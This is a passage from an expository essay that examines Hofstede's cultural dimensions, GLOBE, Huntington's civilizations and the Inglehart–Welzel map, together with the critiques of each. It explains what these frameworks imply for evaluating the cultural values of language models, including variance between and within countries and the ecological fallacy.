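The people surveyed also have to be similar in each country. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede criticized two researchers who had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies who were in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers were surprised that the students' average scores differed from the IBM scores for the Arab region. Hofstede replied that the two groups could not be compared directly, because one was made up of students and the other of IBM staff from around 1970. He thought the interesting result was the differences among the seven student groups.

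AI researchers who give the questionnaire to language models handle the constant in several ways. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets it to 0, while *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) rescales the results to a 0–100 range and compares them with the official scores. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) does not need the constant because it uses only differences, for example between a model's Saudi and American profiles.

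Evaluators still have to choose which human scores to compare the model with. *Calibrated to Whom?* lists two sets for Saudi Arabia. For indulgence, Hofstede Insights gives 52 and a 2021 study by Almutairi and colleagues gives 14. The United States scores 68, so a model should reproduce a gap of either 16 or 54 points. The 54-point gap is also a difference between scores from two studies, so the constants cancel only if both studies anchored their scores the same way.

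### McSweeney's objections

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked the framework in a long article in the journal *Human Relations*. He objected that Hofstede had studied one company, that some of the national samples were tiny, and that nobody can infer a nation's culture from a few of its office workers. Hofstede replied in the same journal.

IBM's staff were unusual, since most were well-educated, well-paid men in white-collar jobs. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured only the differences between countries. If IBM staff differ from the public in the same way everywhere, comparing IBM staff across countries still reveals those differences.

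Comparing IBM staff shows how countries differ only if the staff differ from the public by the same amount in each country. If the public would score 40 for individualism in one country and 60 in another, and IBM staff score 20 points higher in both, the staff score 60 and 80, which preserves the 20-point gap. But if IBM recruits in the first country from a small, foreign-educated elite that scores 40 points above the public, both groups of staff score 80 and the gap disappears. Matching people by employer and occupation can't rule this out.

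Something similar may have happened with the United States, which had one of the highest individualism scores. The Culture Factor has since lowered that score substantially and suggests the original may have been too high because IBM's American sample was mostly white.

McSweeney's criticism of the sample sizes was right for some countries. The IBM scores for the Arab region are based on 141 answers from seven countries over two rounds of surveys. Hofstede left the region out of the 1980 book because the national samples were too small, but later published a single combined score for it.

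Even 50 respondents give only a rough score. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 50 answers has a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 1/√50, or about 0.14. The individualism formula in the VSM 2013 combines four averages, each with a weight of 35. If their errors are independent, the score has a standard error of 35 × 0.14 × √4, or about 10 points. Hofstede calculated his original scores differently, but a score based on 50 people would have been similarly rough. A gap of 15 points between two countries with 50 respondents each could easily be due to chance.

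Small samples can't explain the whole pattern, though. Random error would normally weaken the correlations between Hofstede's scores and other data, and his main reply to McSweeney was that he had found many. The first edition of his book listed about 90 significant correlations with other surveys and national statistics, and the 2001 edition listed more than 400. He had also given some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who attended his courses at a Swiss business school. The main differences between countries reappeared, and translation could not explain them because all the managers had answered in English.

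The 400 correlations support the dimensions, but it is hard to tell how strongly without knowing how many others Hofstede tried. He also admitted that "different replications confirm different dimensions", which is a weakness if each dimension is supposed to be a stable feature of national culture. McSweeney (2010), in *HOW NOT TO DO CROSS CULTURAL ANALYSIS*, examined one case that Hofstede had often used to show the scores' predictive power, and found that they had none in that case.

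Hofstede said that he inferred national culture from employees by ordinary statistical inference, as all survey researchers do. But ordinary inference starts from a random sample of the population, and IBM's staff were not one. He gave a better answer in the article's title. He wrote that dimensions are constructs that people invent because they help to explain and predict behaviour, and that researchers should drop them when they stop doing so. That standard is sensible, and it means that each dimension has to be judged separately.

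Neither side's argument supports using the scores to describe individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) quotes Hofstede's estimate that nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the total variance in his data.

### Could the scores simply reflect wealth?

R. F. Baskerville, an accounting researcher, objected in *Hofstede Never Studied Culture* (2003) that the scores may reflect countries' wealth and institutions more than their culture. Hofstede himself supplied some of the evidence when he listed correlations with national income per person and income inequality, among others, in support of his dimensions. He took these correlations as a sign that the scores measured something important, but one would also expect them if the scores measured wealth.

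In his reply to McSweeney, Hofstede accepted that economic, political or institutional factors often explain behaviour better than culture does. He also believed that culture and institutions shape each other. If they do, we can't tell from a correlation between them which came first.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel analyzed World Values Survey and European Values Study data on 495,011 people in 110 countries. They found that economic development and the replacement of older generations by younger ones explained much of the change in values. But roughly half of the variation in national orientations was unique to each country and seemed to go back to its distant history.

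So wealth is probably much of what the scores measure, but not all of it. Baskerville's objection about institutions is harder to answer, because a country's distant history also shaped its courts, schools and land ownership. Separating culture from wealth and institutions matters little if a team only wants a varied set of countries, but it matters a lot if the team finds that its chatbot performs worse in collectivist countries and blames culture. That explanation could be wrong, because many of those countries are also poor and have produced less of the text that models learn from.

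### Testing the VSM 2013

Hofstede revised his questionnaire several times without publishing evidence that the questions in each new scale belonged together. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales in the latest version by surveying 22,863 people in 57 countries in 2019 and 2020.

They first calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions in a scale move together. For four standardized questions with an average correlation of r, the formula is:

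α = 4r / (1 + 3r)

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37. Gerlach and Eriksson correlated country averages because Hofstede's theory is about countries. The third column below comes from solving the formula for r.

| Scale | Alpha | Average correlation between questions | Correlation with official scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
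| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Alpha falls below zero when answers to the questions tend to move in opposite directions, even after researchers reverse the scores on questions that point the other way. On power distance, a country that scored high on one question was slightly more likely to score low on another. The alpha of −0.71 comes from an average correlation of only −0.12, so the four questions are close to unrelated, and adding them up makes little sense if they are meant to reflect one attitude.

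Hofstede had dismissed an earlier finding of this kind, arguing that the scales must be reliable because the scores were valid. His argument resembles the defence of the Inglehart–Welzel map as a formative measure. A formative scale can have a low alpha and still produce useful totals, but those totals should agree with other measures of the same thing, and here they barely did. Based on the correlations in the last column, the new scores share between 3 and 8 percent of their variance with the official ones, and all three confidence intervals include zero.

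The choice of questions is the most likely cause. Only one of the four power distance questions, the one about having two bosses, resembles a question from the original study. That question alone had a correlation of 0.54 with the official scores, compared with 0.17 for the whole scale. For indulgence, the question about happiness also correlated more strongly alone (0.40) than the full scale did (0.28).

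Old data can explain only some of the failure. Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with scores that Taras and colleagues compiled from studies from 2000 to 2010. The correlation rose to 0.41 for individualism but was 0.14 for power distance.

The sample is the study's main weakness. Students made up 79 percent of it, the average age was about 25, and many respondents had probably never had the kind of job the questions ask about. To check whether such people could represent their countries, the researchers compared their answers about autonomy with those of nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and found a correlation of 0.65 across 46 countries. They also recalculated the alphas using only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, in case differences in who took part had affected the results. The alphas remained low, at 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37.

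The autonomy check makes it hard to attribute the results to the student samples. It isn't conclusive, because young people might resemble their compatriots on autonomy and still have different views about bosses. A survey of working adults could well produce somewhat better results, but they would have to be far better to support the power distance scale.

### Which dimensions survive?

The dimensions could still be right even if the questionnaire is poor. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2017) tested them with existing data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. The test is especially informative because Minkov had worked closely with Hofstede and co-wrote the VSM 2013 manual.

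Individualism held up well. Power distance seemed to be part of individualism rather than a separate dimension. Long-term orientation needed a thorough redesign, and Minkov renamed it flexibility–monumentalism. The revised dimension separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa, much like the second factor Fog found in his review of 33 studies. It was also the best predictor of national differences in educational achievement.

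Minkov rejected the other two dimensions from the IBM study. Answers to the uncertainty avoidance questions did not correlate consistently with one another, and the scores failed to predict trust, racism or how much people value job security. Masculinity had a more basic problem, because the dimension assumes that countries which care more about "masculine" goals, such as success, care less about "feminine" ones, such as helping others. In Minkov's data, countries that cared more about one kind of goal also cared more about the other. He concluded that both dimensions were artifacts of the IBM data, which by Hofstede's own standard is a reason to drop them.

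Other researchers' data also support the individualism dimension. The online supplement to *Individualism-Collectivism* compares five measures of individualism or closely related ideas across 37 countries. Hofstede's original scores correlate at 0.70 to 0.79 with the other four, which come from Minkov, the World Values Survey, GLOBE and Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. The newer measures correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.81 to 0.92. The original scores therefore measured something real, but they are now the least accurate of the five or the most out of date.

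The Culture Factor has updated only some of the official scores. In October 2023 it replaced those for individualism and long-term orientation, using the survey in *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017) and later studies that extended it. It still publishes scores for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. A country's six official scores can therefore come from different groups of people surveyed decades apart. An AI paper that cites "Hofstede's scores" needs to include the date they were retrieved, especially since a technical error put an older set back on the website for a week in March 2025.

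Beugelsdijk and Welzel went further and rebuilt the framework from scratch. Hofstede treated national cultures as very stable, whereas Inglehart expected values to change from one generation to the next, and they wanted to combine the two approaches. Using questions similar to Hofstede's from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, they found three dimensions:

- Collectivism–Individualism.
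- Duty–Joy, or how far people put discipline ahead of enjoying life.
- Distrust–Trust, which covers trust in other people and in institutions.

They then compared people born in different parts of the twentieth century. As countries grew richer, younger generations became more individualistic and more focused on joy, while trust showed no clear trend. Countries develop at different speeds, so the gaps between them can change too. Hofstede's scores from around 1970 are therefore not a reliable substitute for current ones.

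Minkov found two dimensions and Beugelsdijk and Welzel found three, but these results are less contradictory than they seem because the researchers started from different questions and both analyses found individualism. There is decent evidence for evaluations that rely on individualism, but very little for those that report a model's masculinity score.

### GLOBE and the gap between practices and values

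GLOBE was an attempt to extend this kind of research beyond one company. In the mid-1990s, about 170 researchers led by the American management scholar Robert House surveyed some 17,000 middle managers at 951 local organizations in food processing, financial services and telecommunications.

GLOBE took the names of two of its nine dimensions, power distance and uncertainty avoidance, from Hofstede. It split collectivism into institutional collectivism (how far organizations and society encourage people to share resources and act together) and in-group collectivism (loyalty to one's family or organization). It replaced masculinity with assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. The other three dimensions are future orientation, performance orientation and humane orientation (how far a society encourages fairness, generosity and kindness).

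The managers answered each set of questions twice, once for how things are in their society, which GLOBE calls practices, and once for how things should be, which it calls values. On most of the nine dimensions, the two sets of scores correlate negatively across countries, although one would expect societies that value planning ahead, for example, to do more of it.

One explanation is that people want more of whatever they lack. Suppose managers in country A rate their society 3 out of 7 for planning ahead and say it should be 6, while managers in country B rate theirs 5 and say it should be 5.5. Country A scores lower on practices and higher on values, although both groups want more planning. If A planned ahead as much as B, its managers might also answer 5.5. The "values" score would then measure an unmet need as much as a lasting belief.

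People's standards may also affect how they describe their society. Managers who strongly value planning may notice every missed deadline and give their country a low rating for practices. Both explanations could be true, and the country averages alone can't separate them.

Hofstede's questionnaire may have the same problem. People with insecure jobs have good reason to call job security important, and the VSM formula would then score their country as less individualistic. The score might rise after a few years of steady employment even if nobody's view of the individual and the group had changed.

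An AI team that uses GLOBE has to decide whether to test for practices or values. *JuICE* scores models' answers on the value scales. If a model accurately described a strict office hierarchy in a country where most managers wanted a looser one, its answer would match the country's power distance score for practices but not for values.

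## Do civilizations divide the world into usable groups?

Hofstede and GLOBE give each country a score, whereas a civilization typology only sorts countries into blocs. This appeals to AI teams because testing a model in eight places costs far less than testing it in 190. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, drew up his typology to predict wars, and most statistical studies have found little support for his prediction. For evaluation, though, people within a bloc only need to resemble one another, and they seem to do so on some topics but not others.

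### Huntington's list

Huntington's 1993 Foreign Affairs article, *The Clash of Civilizations?*, defines a civilization as the broadest cultural identity people have, short of being human. Someone in Rome might identify as Roman, Italian, Catholic, Christian, European and Western. Their civilization is "Western" because that is the broadest group they strongly identify with. The article lists seven or eight civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and "possibly" African.

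Huntington defined civilizations by history, language, culture, tradition and, above all, religion, together with how people see themselves. He gave no rule for weighing these criteria, so nobody can compute his list of civilizations from data. Latin America and the West are both largely Christian, but he separated them. Buddhism is a major world religion, but in his 1996 book he said it had not produced a major civilization, because it had nearly died out in India and had blended into existing cultures in China and Japan.

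The book also renamed the Confucian civilization "Sinic" to include Vietnam, Korea and Chinese communities abroad. Huntington admitted in the book that Latin America could be treated as part of the West, but he kept it separate because that suited an analysis of international politics. An evaluator who uses his list therefore adopts a choice he made for a different purpose.

Other scholars list different civilizations. Huntington cites Matthew Melko's literature review, which found reasonable agreement on only five living civilizations (Chinese, Japanese, Indian, Islamic and Western). The Orthodox, Latin American and African blocs are more debatable. Readers also disagree on how many civilizations Huntington identifies. The political scientist Stephen Walt, reviewing the book, counted six, plus two possible ones, while an article in the magazine The Fountain counted nine on Huntington's map,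 including a Buddhist one.

The typology remains popular despite all this. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reports that Huntington's "Clash" appears on 4,317 university syllabi, slightly more than *Hamlet*, although scholars don't think highly of it.

### Conflict and resemblance

Huntington's main claim was that the most important conflicts after the Cold War would occur between countries and groups from different civilizations. An evaluator needs the narrower claim that members of a civilization are more like each other than like outsiders in whatever the evaluation measures.

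Either claim could be true without the other. Countries with nearly identical values can fight over a border, and very different values don't necessarily give countries a reason to fight. Huntington also believed that people within a civilization resemble each other. He wrote that people of different civilizations have different views on God, the family, the state, liberty and equality, but he offered this as background to his argument about war and didn't measure it.

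To see how blocs can account for variation between countries, suppose three countries in one bloc average 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-point question, and three in another average 4, 6 and 8. The bloc averages are 4 and 6, and the overall average is 5. The squared distances of the six countries' scores from 5 add up to 22. If each country's score is replaced with its bloc's average, they add up to 6. The blocs therefore account for 6/22, or 27 percent, of the variation between countries.

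The blocs differ on average, but they would make poor groups for a benchmark that tests one country from each. The team could pick the country in the first bloc that scored 6, which is exactly the second bloc's average.

Blocs are even worse at describing individuals. Because a bloc is made up of whole countries, sorting people into blocs can't account for more of the variance among them than sorting them into countries, which accounts for 4.2 percent in Hofstede's data.

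### Said and Sen

The literary scholar Edward Said criticized the typology in *The Clash of Ignorance*, an essay he wrote for The Nation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that Huntington ignored the plurality within each civilization and the fact that the main dispute within most modern cultures is over how to define the culture. The Economist had praised Huntington's remark that the world's billion or so Muslims are convinced of their culture's superiority and obsessed with its lack of power. Said asked whether Huntington had canvassed 100 Indonesians, 200 Moroccans, 500 Egyptians and 50 Bosnians and, if he had, what sort of sample that would be.

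Said's objection is very strong against a benchmark that scores answers by bloc. If Muslims disagree among themselves about divorce, a benchmark with a single "Islamic" answer penalizes a model for giving an answer that other Muslims accept. The objection is weaker against a team that uses the blocs only to choose which countries to study, because the team can include several countries from the Islamic bloc and record the disagreement it finds there.

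The economist Amartya Sen argued in *A World Not Neatly Divided* (2001) that Huntington's theory of clashing civilizations fails regardless of whether civilizations must clash. In *Identity and Violence*, he called it a conceptual flaw to see people in terms of only one affiliation. He added that such theories have to overlook the mixture of religions in most countries. India, for example, is the core of Huntington's Hindu civilization but has about 200 million Muslims.

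Huntington accepts that people have several identities, but the six he gives his example of a Roman are nested, each wider than the last, while Sen's point is about identities that cut across one another. A nurse in Senegal who asks a chatbot how to cope with night shifts may have more in common with a nurse in Portugal than with a Senegalese fisherman. If she asks about fasting during Ramadan, the fisherman is probably the better comparison. No fixed list of groups, whether of countries or civilizations, can suit both questions.

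### "If Not Civilizations, What?"

Huntington replied to his early critics in an essay reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *Clash of Civilizations at 20*. He accepted that his picture left out a lot, but argued that people can't think about world politics without a simplified picture. He also argued that exceptions don't refute such a picture, and that only an alternative that explains more of the important facts just as simply can.

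This is a reasonable standard, and Huntington's book gives an example of how to apply it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who explains wars by competition between states, had warned of war between Russia and Ukraine. Huntington thought such a war was less likely because both countries are largely Orthodox. He thought Ukraine might instead split between its Orthodox east and its west, where many people belong to a Catholic church with eastern rites. Ukraine's internal divisions did matter in 2014, but Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is much closer to what Mearsheimer feared, so Mearsheimer's theory did better on the example Huntington chose.

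In defending his theory, Huntington assumed that critics had to propose something other than civilizations. Hayward Alker (1995), in *If Not Huntington's "Civilizations," Then Whose?*, pointed out that they could also propose different civilizations. Similarly, evaluators who reject Huntington's eight blocs seldom have to give up groups altogether, since they could group countries by language, income or region. They can then use the calculation above to check which grouping accounts for the most variation in their own results.

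### Tests of the conflict claim

Huntington reported that slightly less than half of the 48 ethnic conflicts under way in early 1993 were between groups from different civilizations; the rest were within a single civilization. This count is weak evidence either way unless we know how many neighbouring groups belong to different civilizations.

Political scientists have tested whether civilizational differences make conflict more likely by comparing pairs of countries that fought with pairs that didn't. Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, studied military disputes between states from 1950 to 1992. After accounting for shared borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and economic ties, they found that pairs from different civilizations were no more likely to get into a dispute than other pairs. The West was the only civilization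 whose members fought one another significantly less. According to The Fountain, a later version of the analysis put the extra risk for mixed pairs at 12 percent, but if civilization made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 30 percent of the time (p = 0.30).

In *Try Again* (2000), Huntington objected that well over 90 percent of the period fell within the Cold War, while his thesis was about what came afterwards. He was right about the dates, since 40 of the 43 years were before 1990. Russett and Oneal answered that he had used many older conflicts to support his own argument. That is true (the 1993 article goes back 1,300 years), but a study of the Cold War still doesn't test a claim about the years after it. *Clear and Present Strangers* (Henderson and Tucker, 2001) has the same problem, because it covers wars between 1816 and 1992. It found no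 significant link between civilization and war during the Cold War, which fits Huntington's view that ideology mattered more at the time.

The effect of civilizational differences on conflict may well depend on the period. In data on disputes from 1816 to 2001, belonging to different civilizations raised the probability of conflict between two states by about 64 percent after the Cold War and had no significant effect during it. This is the best statistical evidence for Huntington's prediction, though the post-Cold War data cover only about a dozen years. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) found instead that violence was, if anything, more likely within civilizations than between them. They also found that two states were especially prone to conflict when the majority group in one was a minority in the other. Such groups are usually far smaller than a civilization.

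In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, Che (2019) tried to meet Huntington's objections by covering 1989 to 2015 and including rebel groups as well as states. The data are 1,765 "dyad-years", each covering one pair of opponents in one year. A dyad-year counts as armed conflict if at least 25 people died in battle. Opponents from the same civilization fought in 78.7 percent of their dyad-years, compared with 70.9 percent for opponents from different civilizations. After Che allowed for other causes of war, the odds of fighting were about half as high for pairs from different civilizations (odds ratio 0.49).

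Che included only pairs that had fought at some point, and only the years from their first fighting to their last. The comparison therefore measures how continuously opponents fight once they have started. Huntington predicted that mixed pairs would be more likely to start fighting, which this comparison can't test, so the result isn't decisive against him.

The result also depends on who counts as belonging to the same civilization. Che first assigned rebels to the civilization of the country they lived in, which made 92 percent of the dyad-years "same civilization". When Che recoded the pairs by whether either side saw the other as culturally different, the share of conflict years that crossed a cultural divide rose from 7 to 60 percent, and the difference in the odds of fighting was no longer statistically significant.

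In many of the recoded conflicts, an Islamist movement fights the government of a mostly Muslim country, as with the Taliban in Afghanistan. These movements regard the governments they fight as secular and Western. Their wars are partly about what an Islamic society should be, so they fit Said's picture of people within a culture arguing over how to define it better than they fit Huntington's picture of civilizations in conflict with each other.

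### Tests closer to the resemblance claim

All of those studies concern war, so a team building a chatbot benchmark can largely set them aside. Surveys are more relevant. In *Islam & the West: Testing the Clash of Civilizations Thesis*, Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart used the World Values Survey to compare Muslim and Western publics. The two had similar views of democracy but very different views of gender and sexuality.

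So this division would help a team testing advice about dating or divorce, but do little for a team testing how a model explains elections. Even on topics where the blocs' averages differ, the countries inside each bloc may disagree. The size of the gap between the averages is also uncertain, given the trouble Sokolov had comparing answers about homosexuality across Muslim-majority countries.

Countries from different civilizations can also give similar answers to a single question. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared a Google language model's answers with national survey answers about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours. The model was closest to Russia and Vietnam. Huntington puts Russia in the Orthodox civilization and Vietnam in the Sinic one, but since both were close to the model, their answers were probably fairly similar.

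The most favourable evidence for the typology is a 2015 study by Bogdan State and colleagues, which reported that email and messaging ties between countries follow Huntington's blocs reasonably well. This suggests that he didn't simply invent the blocs. But people write to relatives, customers and speakers of their own language, whose values they may not share. The study measures contact, so it supports the resemblance claim only indirectly and the conflict claim hardly at all.

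### From civilizations to cultural zones

Huntington's blocs reached AI research mainly through the Inglehart–Welzel map. In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared the blocs with World Values Survey data and used them as a guide in drawing boundaries around countries on an early version of the map. The survey answers determine only where each country sits on the map. Researchers draw the zones by hand, based partly on those positions and partly on religion, language and history.

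The two lists still overlap, though the match is loose.

| Huntington's civilization | Nearest zone on the 2023 map |
|---|---|
| Western | Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, English-speaking |
| Slavic-Orthodox | Orthodox Europe |
| Latin American | Latin America |
| Confucian (later Sinic) and Japanese | Confucian |
| Islamic and African | African-Islamic |
| Hindu | West and South Asia |

The map splits the West into three zones and merges blocs outside the West that Huntington kept separate. A team that picks one country per group would choose three Western countries out of eight using the map, and one out of eight using Huntington's list.

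Countries with a shared history often sit close together on the map even before anyone draws zones around them, and they did in Fog's analysis too. This supports a modest version of the claim that countries in the same civilization have similar values, at least for averages on the questions behind the map. The zones themselves are weaker evidence, and treating them as proof is partly circular, because the lines are drawn around countries that are already close together.

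The "African-Islamic" zone is the hardest to defend as a culture. It puts Ghana, which is mostly Christian, together with Yemen. Both countries are very traditional by the map's measure, but Yemen stands out for the importance people place on God, and Ghana for national pride and respect for authority. Huntington would have separated them, and Welzel does so in the ten zones he uses for his emancipative values index. Testing a chatbot in Yemen would be a poor guide to how well it works in Ghana.

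The Philippines presents a different problem, because the map puts it in "Latin America". This makes some sense, since the country is mostly Catholic, Spain ruled it for more than 300 years, and its survey answers place it near Latin American countries. But Filipinos speak different languages, eat different food and live an ocean away. The zone might be a fair guide to their views on abortion, but it would be a poor guide to what guests bring to a wedding in Manila.

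Researchers using Huntington's own list have also disagreed about the Philippines. The Fountain's study classed it as Sinic, while Russett and Oneal classed it as Western. The Fountain's study also classed Israel as Islamic because Huntington's map seemed to require it, while remarking that this made no sense. A team would want the typology to settle borderline cases like these.

The zones have also changed between editions of the map. Inglehart and Baker's version had separate zones for Africa and South Asia. The edition based on surveys from 2010 to 2014 had an African-Islamic zone and gave the Baltic states their own zone. By 2023 the Baltic zone was gone and "South Asia" had become "West and South Asia". A country can therefore change zones because its people's answers change or because someone redraws the boundaries. An evaluation that reports testing "every cultural zone" has to name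 the edition, as Johnson does, and list the countries it tested.

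## Can a country stand for a culture?

The Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's dimensions give different accounts of how countries differ, but both assign each country a single position. AI benchmarks of values usually do the same. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) argues that a country can stand in for a culture only if its people hold similar values and those values differ from the values of people elsewhere.

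In surveys, people from the same country disagree far more than one would expect if a country could stand for a culture. Country averages still differ in recognizable ways, so they are useful for comparing countries but a poor guide to what a particular person thinks.

### Variance between and within countries

Suppose three people in each of two countries answer a question on a ten-point scale. In country A they answer 2, 5 and 8, and in country B they answer 4, 7 and 10. The country averages are 5 and 7, and the average for all six people is 6.

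Between-country variance measures how far the country averages lie from the overall average. Here each country average lies 1 point away, so the variance is 1. Within-country variance measures how far people lie from their own country's average. In both countries, those distances are 3, 0 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The total variance is 1 + 6 = 7, and differences between countries account for 1/7 of it, or about 14 percent.

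This matters for the claim that the map's two dimensions capture about 70 percent of the differences among countries. Suppose countries account for 10 percent of the variance in people's values (a round number, for illustration only). The share of the variance among people that the two dimensions capture is then:

0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

So the map would capture about 7 percent of the differences among people. Differences between countries that are missing from the map would make up another 3 percent, and differences between people in the same country would make up the other 90 percent.

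With a country share of 10 percent, knowing a stranger's country improves a guess about their answer only slightly. The typical error shrinks by about 5 percent, because √0.90 is 0.95. Suppose one country is a standard deviation above the average country and another is a standard deviation below it. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

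### How large is the country's share?

Taras and colleagues report that Gerhart and Fang reanalyzed Hofstede's data in 2005 and found that country explained between 1 and 7 percent of the variance in answers to the questions behind his scales. Hofstede's own estimate of 4.2 percent falls within that range.

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three much broader datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. Each dataset measured values with a different questionnaire. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They also ruled out two possible distortions: people judging themselves against their compatriots, and some nationalities using rating scales differently.

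Later publications give different figures for how much of the variance in this study is between countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) gives 2 to 12 percent on average, while *Cultures and Persons* (Smith and Bond, 2019) gives 6 to 26 percent, depending on the type of value. The two ranges can't describe the same set of figures, because the average can't be 2 percent if no value falls below 6. They may come from different datasets within the study. Either way, most of the variance is within countries.

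Some of that variance is random error. If half of the 90 percent in the earlier example were error, the country's share of the real differences would rise from 10 percent to 10/55, or 18 percent. Most of the real differences would still be within countries.

People's priorities are also surprisingly similar around the world. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how samples of teachers, students and the general public ranked ten types of value. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide one. A language model that puts benevolence first and power last would therefore fit most countries fairly well, even without any information about them. Questions about conformity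 would probably be more informative, because Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a society shares.

### Do jobs and wealth do better?

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies from 32 countries and regions that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. They compared grouping respondents by country with grouping them in other ways. Country accounted for only 16 to 21 percent of the variance on each of Hofstede's four original dimensions.

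Occupation did much better than country on power distance. A university press release by Shipman (2016), *Study finds nationality is not a good indicator of work-related cultural values*, gives 50.1 percent for occupation, 32.2 percent for socioeconomic status and 20.8 percent for country. Occupation and status also did better than country on individualism, but worse on uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. The result for occupation is striking because it had only seven categories, such as clerk, top manager and student, and a grouping with more categories normally accounts for more variance.

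The three percentages for power distance add up to more than 100, so they overlap. The researchers inferred status largely from people's jobs, and richer countries have more professionals.

A bigger problem is that each data point was the average of a sample. The results therefore describe differences between samples, although the press release presents them as differences between people. If the variance were 1 between countries, 4 between samples from the same country, and 20 between people in the same sample, country would account for 20 percent of the variance between samples (1/5) but only 4 percent of the variance between people (1/25). Occupation's share would shrink from 50 percent to 10 percent. The study is decent evidence that occupation matters more than country for views on hierarchy at work, but it doesn't show that half of the differences between individuals come from their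 jobs.

Taras and colleagues also report that economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment separate people's values better than country does. This is odd, because all three are properties of countries. If each country stayed in one category, grouping by economic freedom would only merge countries, and the merged groups should hardly account for more variance than the separate countries do. The advantage presumably comes from countries changing category over the years, or from gaps in the data, so the finding is a weak reason to stop recording countries.

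Taras and colleagues then used a statistical model to find the best grouping, which for individualism had four groups. These followed personal and national wealth, with poorer people more collectivist and richer people more individualist. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They add that this wouldn't extend to language, food or traditions, for which country may be the best proxy. Sampling by country is therefore much easier to justify for a benchmark about food than for one about how to talk to a boss.

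### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only among group averages. McSweeney (2013) traces the term to a 1958 critique of Émile Durkheim's research on suicide.

The company with the wedding assistant might compare two countries. In the first, 80 percent of people are religious and 70 percent think a couple needs their parents' approval to marry. In the second, 20 percent are religious and 30 percent think approval is necessary. Because this view is more common in the more religious country, the company might program the assistant to assume that religious users hold it. But within each country, religious and non-religious people could be equally likely to hold it. The assumption would then be wrong for 70 percent of religious users from the second country.

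The same thing can happen to the correlations that hold a cultural scale together. If countries account for a share s of the variance in each of two questions, the correlation among all people is:

r(people) = s × r(country averages) + (1 − s) × r(within countries)

Suppose the two questions correlate at 0.80 among country averages and at 0.05 among people in the same country, and s is 0.10. Then the correlation among all people, regardless of country, is 0.08 + 0.045, or about 0.13. The questions together make a strong scale for comparing countries but hardly work at all as a scale for comparing individuals.

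In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, Brewer and Venaik (2014) object to using the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture scales to describe individuals or organizations. The questions in these scales correlate among countries, but not in the same way among individuals or organizations. Researchers often overlook this difference despite warnings, as Brewer and Venaik illustrate by analyzing five articles from leading journals. They had already criticized researchers and teachers for applying the scores to individuals in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012).

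AI researchers run the same risk when they turn a country's power distance score into a phrase like "highly hierarchical" and have a model play a person from that country. Power distance describes a difference between countries, and the attitudes on the scale may not all go together in any type of person.

*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) extends McSweeney's criticism to a stronger version of the fallacy, which he calls mono-deterministic. A writer who commits it assumes that individuals resemble the national average and that national culture causes what they do, leaving no room for other influences or people's own choices. For example, someone might attribute a Malaysian engineer's silence in a meeting to Malaysia's power distance score, when the engineer may be new to the firm or have nothing to add.

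In notes for a talk, McSweeney points out that people make the same inference from larger units, including religions and Huntington's civilizations, and apply it to groups as small as a neighbourhood. An evaluation that tests a model in one "Confucian" country and then describes how the model serves Confucian users makes two such inferences, from the Confucian zone to the country and from the country to the person.

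McSweeney concludes that accounts of behaviour inside a country that start from national values are "invalid and misleading". That is right about explanations of particular people, but it goes too far if it means that country is no help at all. Country is a weak predictor, but the 68 percent in the earlier example is still better than a coin toss. An assistant that knows nothing else about a user could reasonably start with an assumption based on country, as long as it drops that assumption once the user tells it more.

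### The case for nations

If national borders have no bearing on culture, a region should often resemble foreign regions more than it resembles the rest of its own country. Minkov and Hofstede tested this in 2012 with World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries, using 26 questions about values. They used cluster analysis, which starts with each region as its own cluster, joins the two with the most similar pattern of answers, and repeats this until only a few clusters remain.

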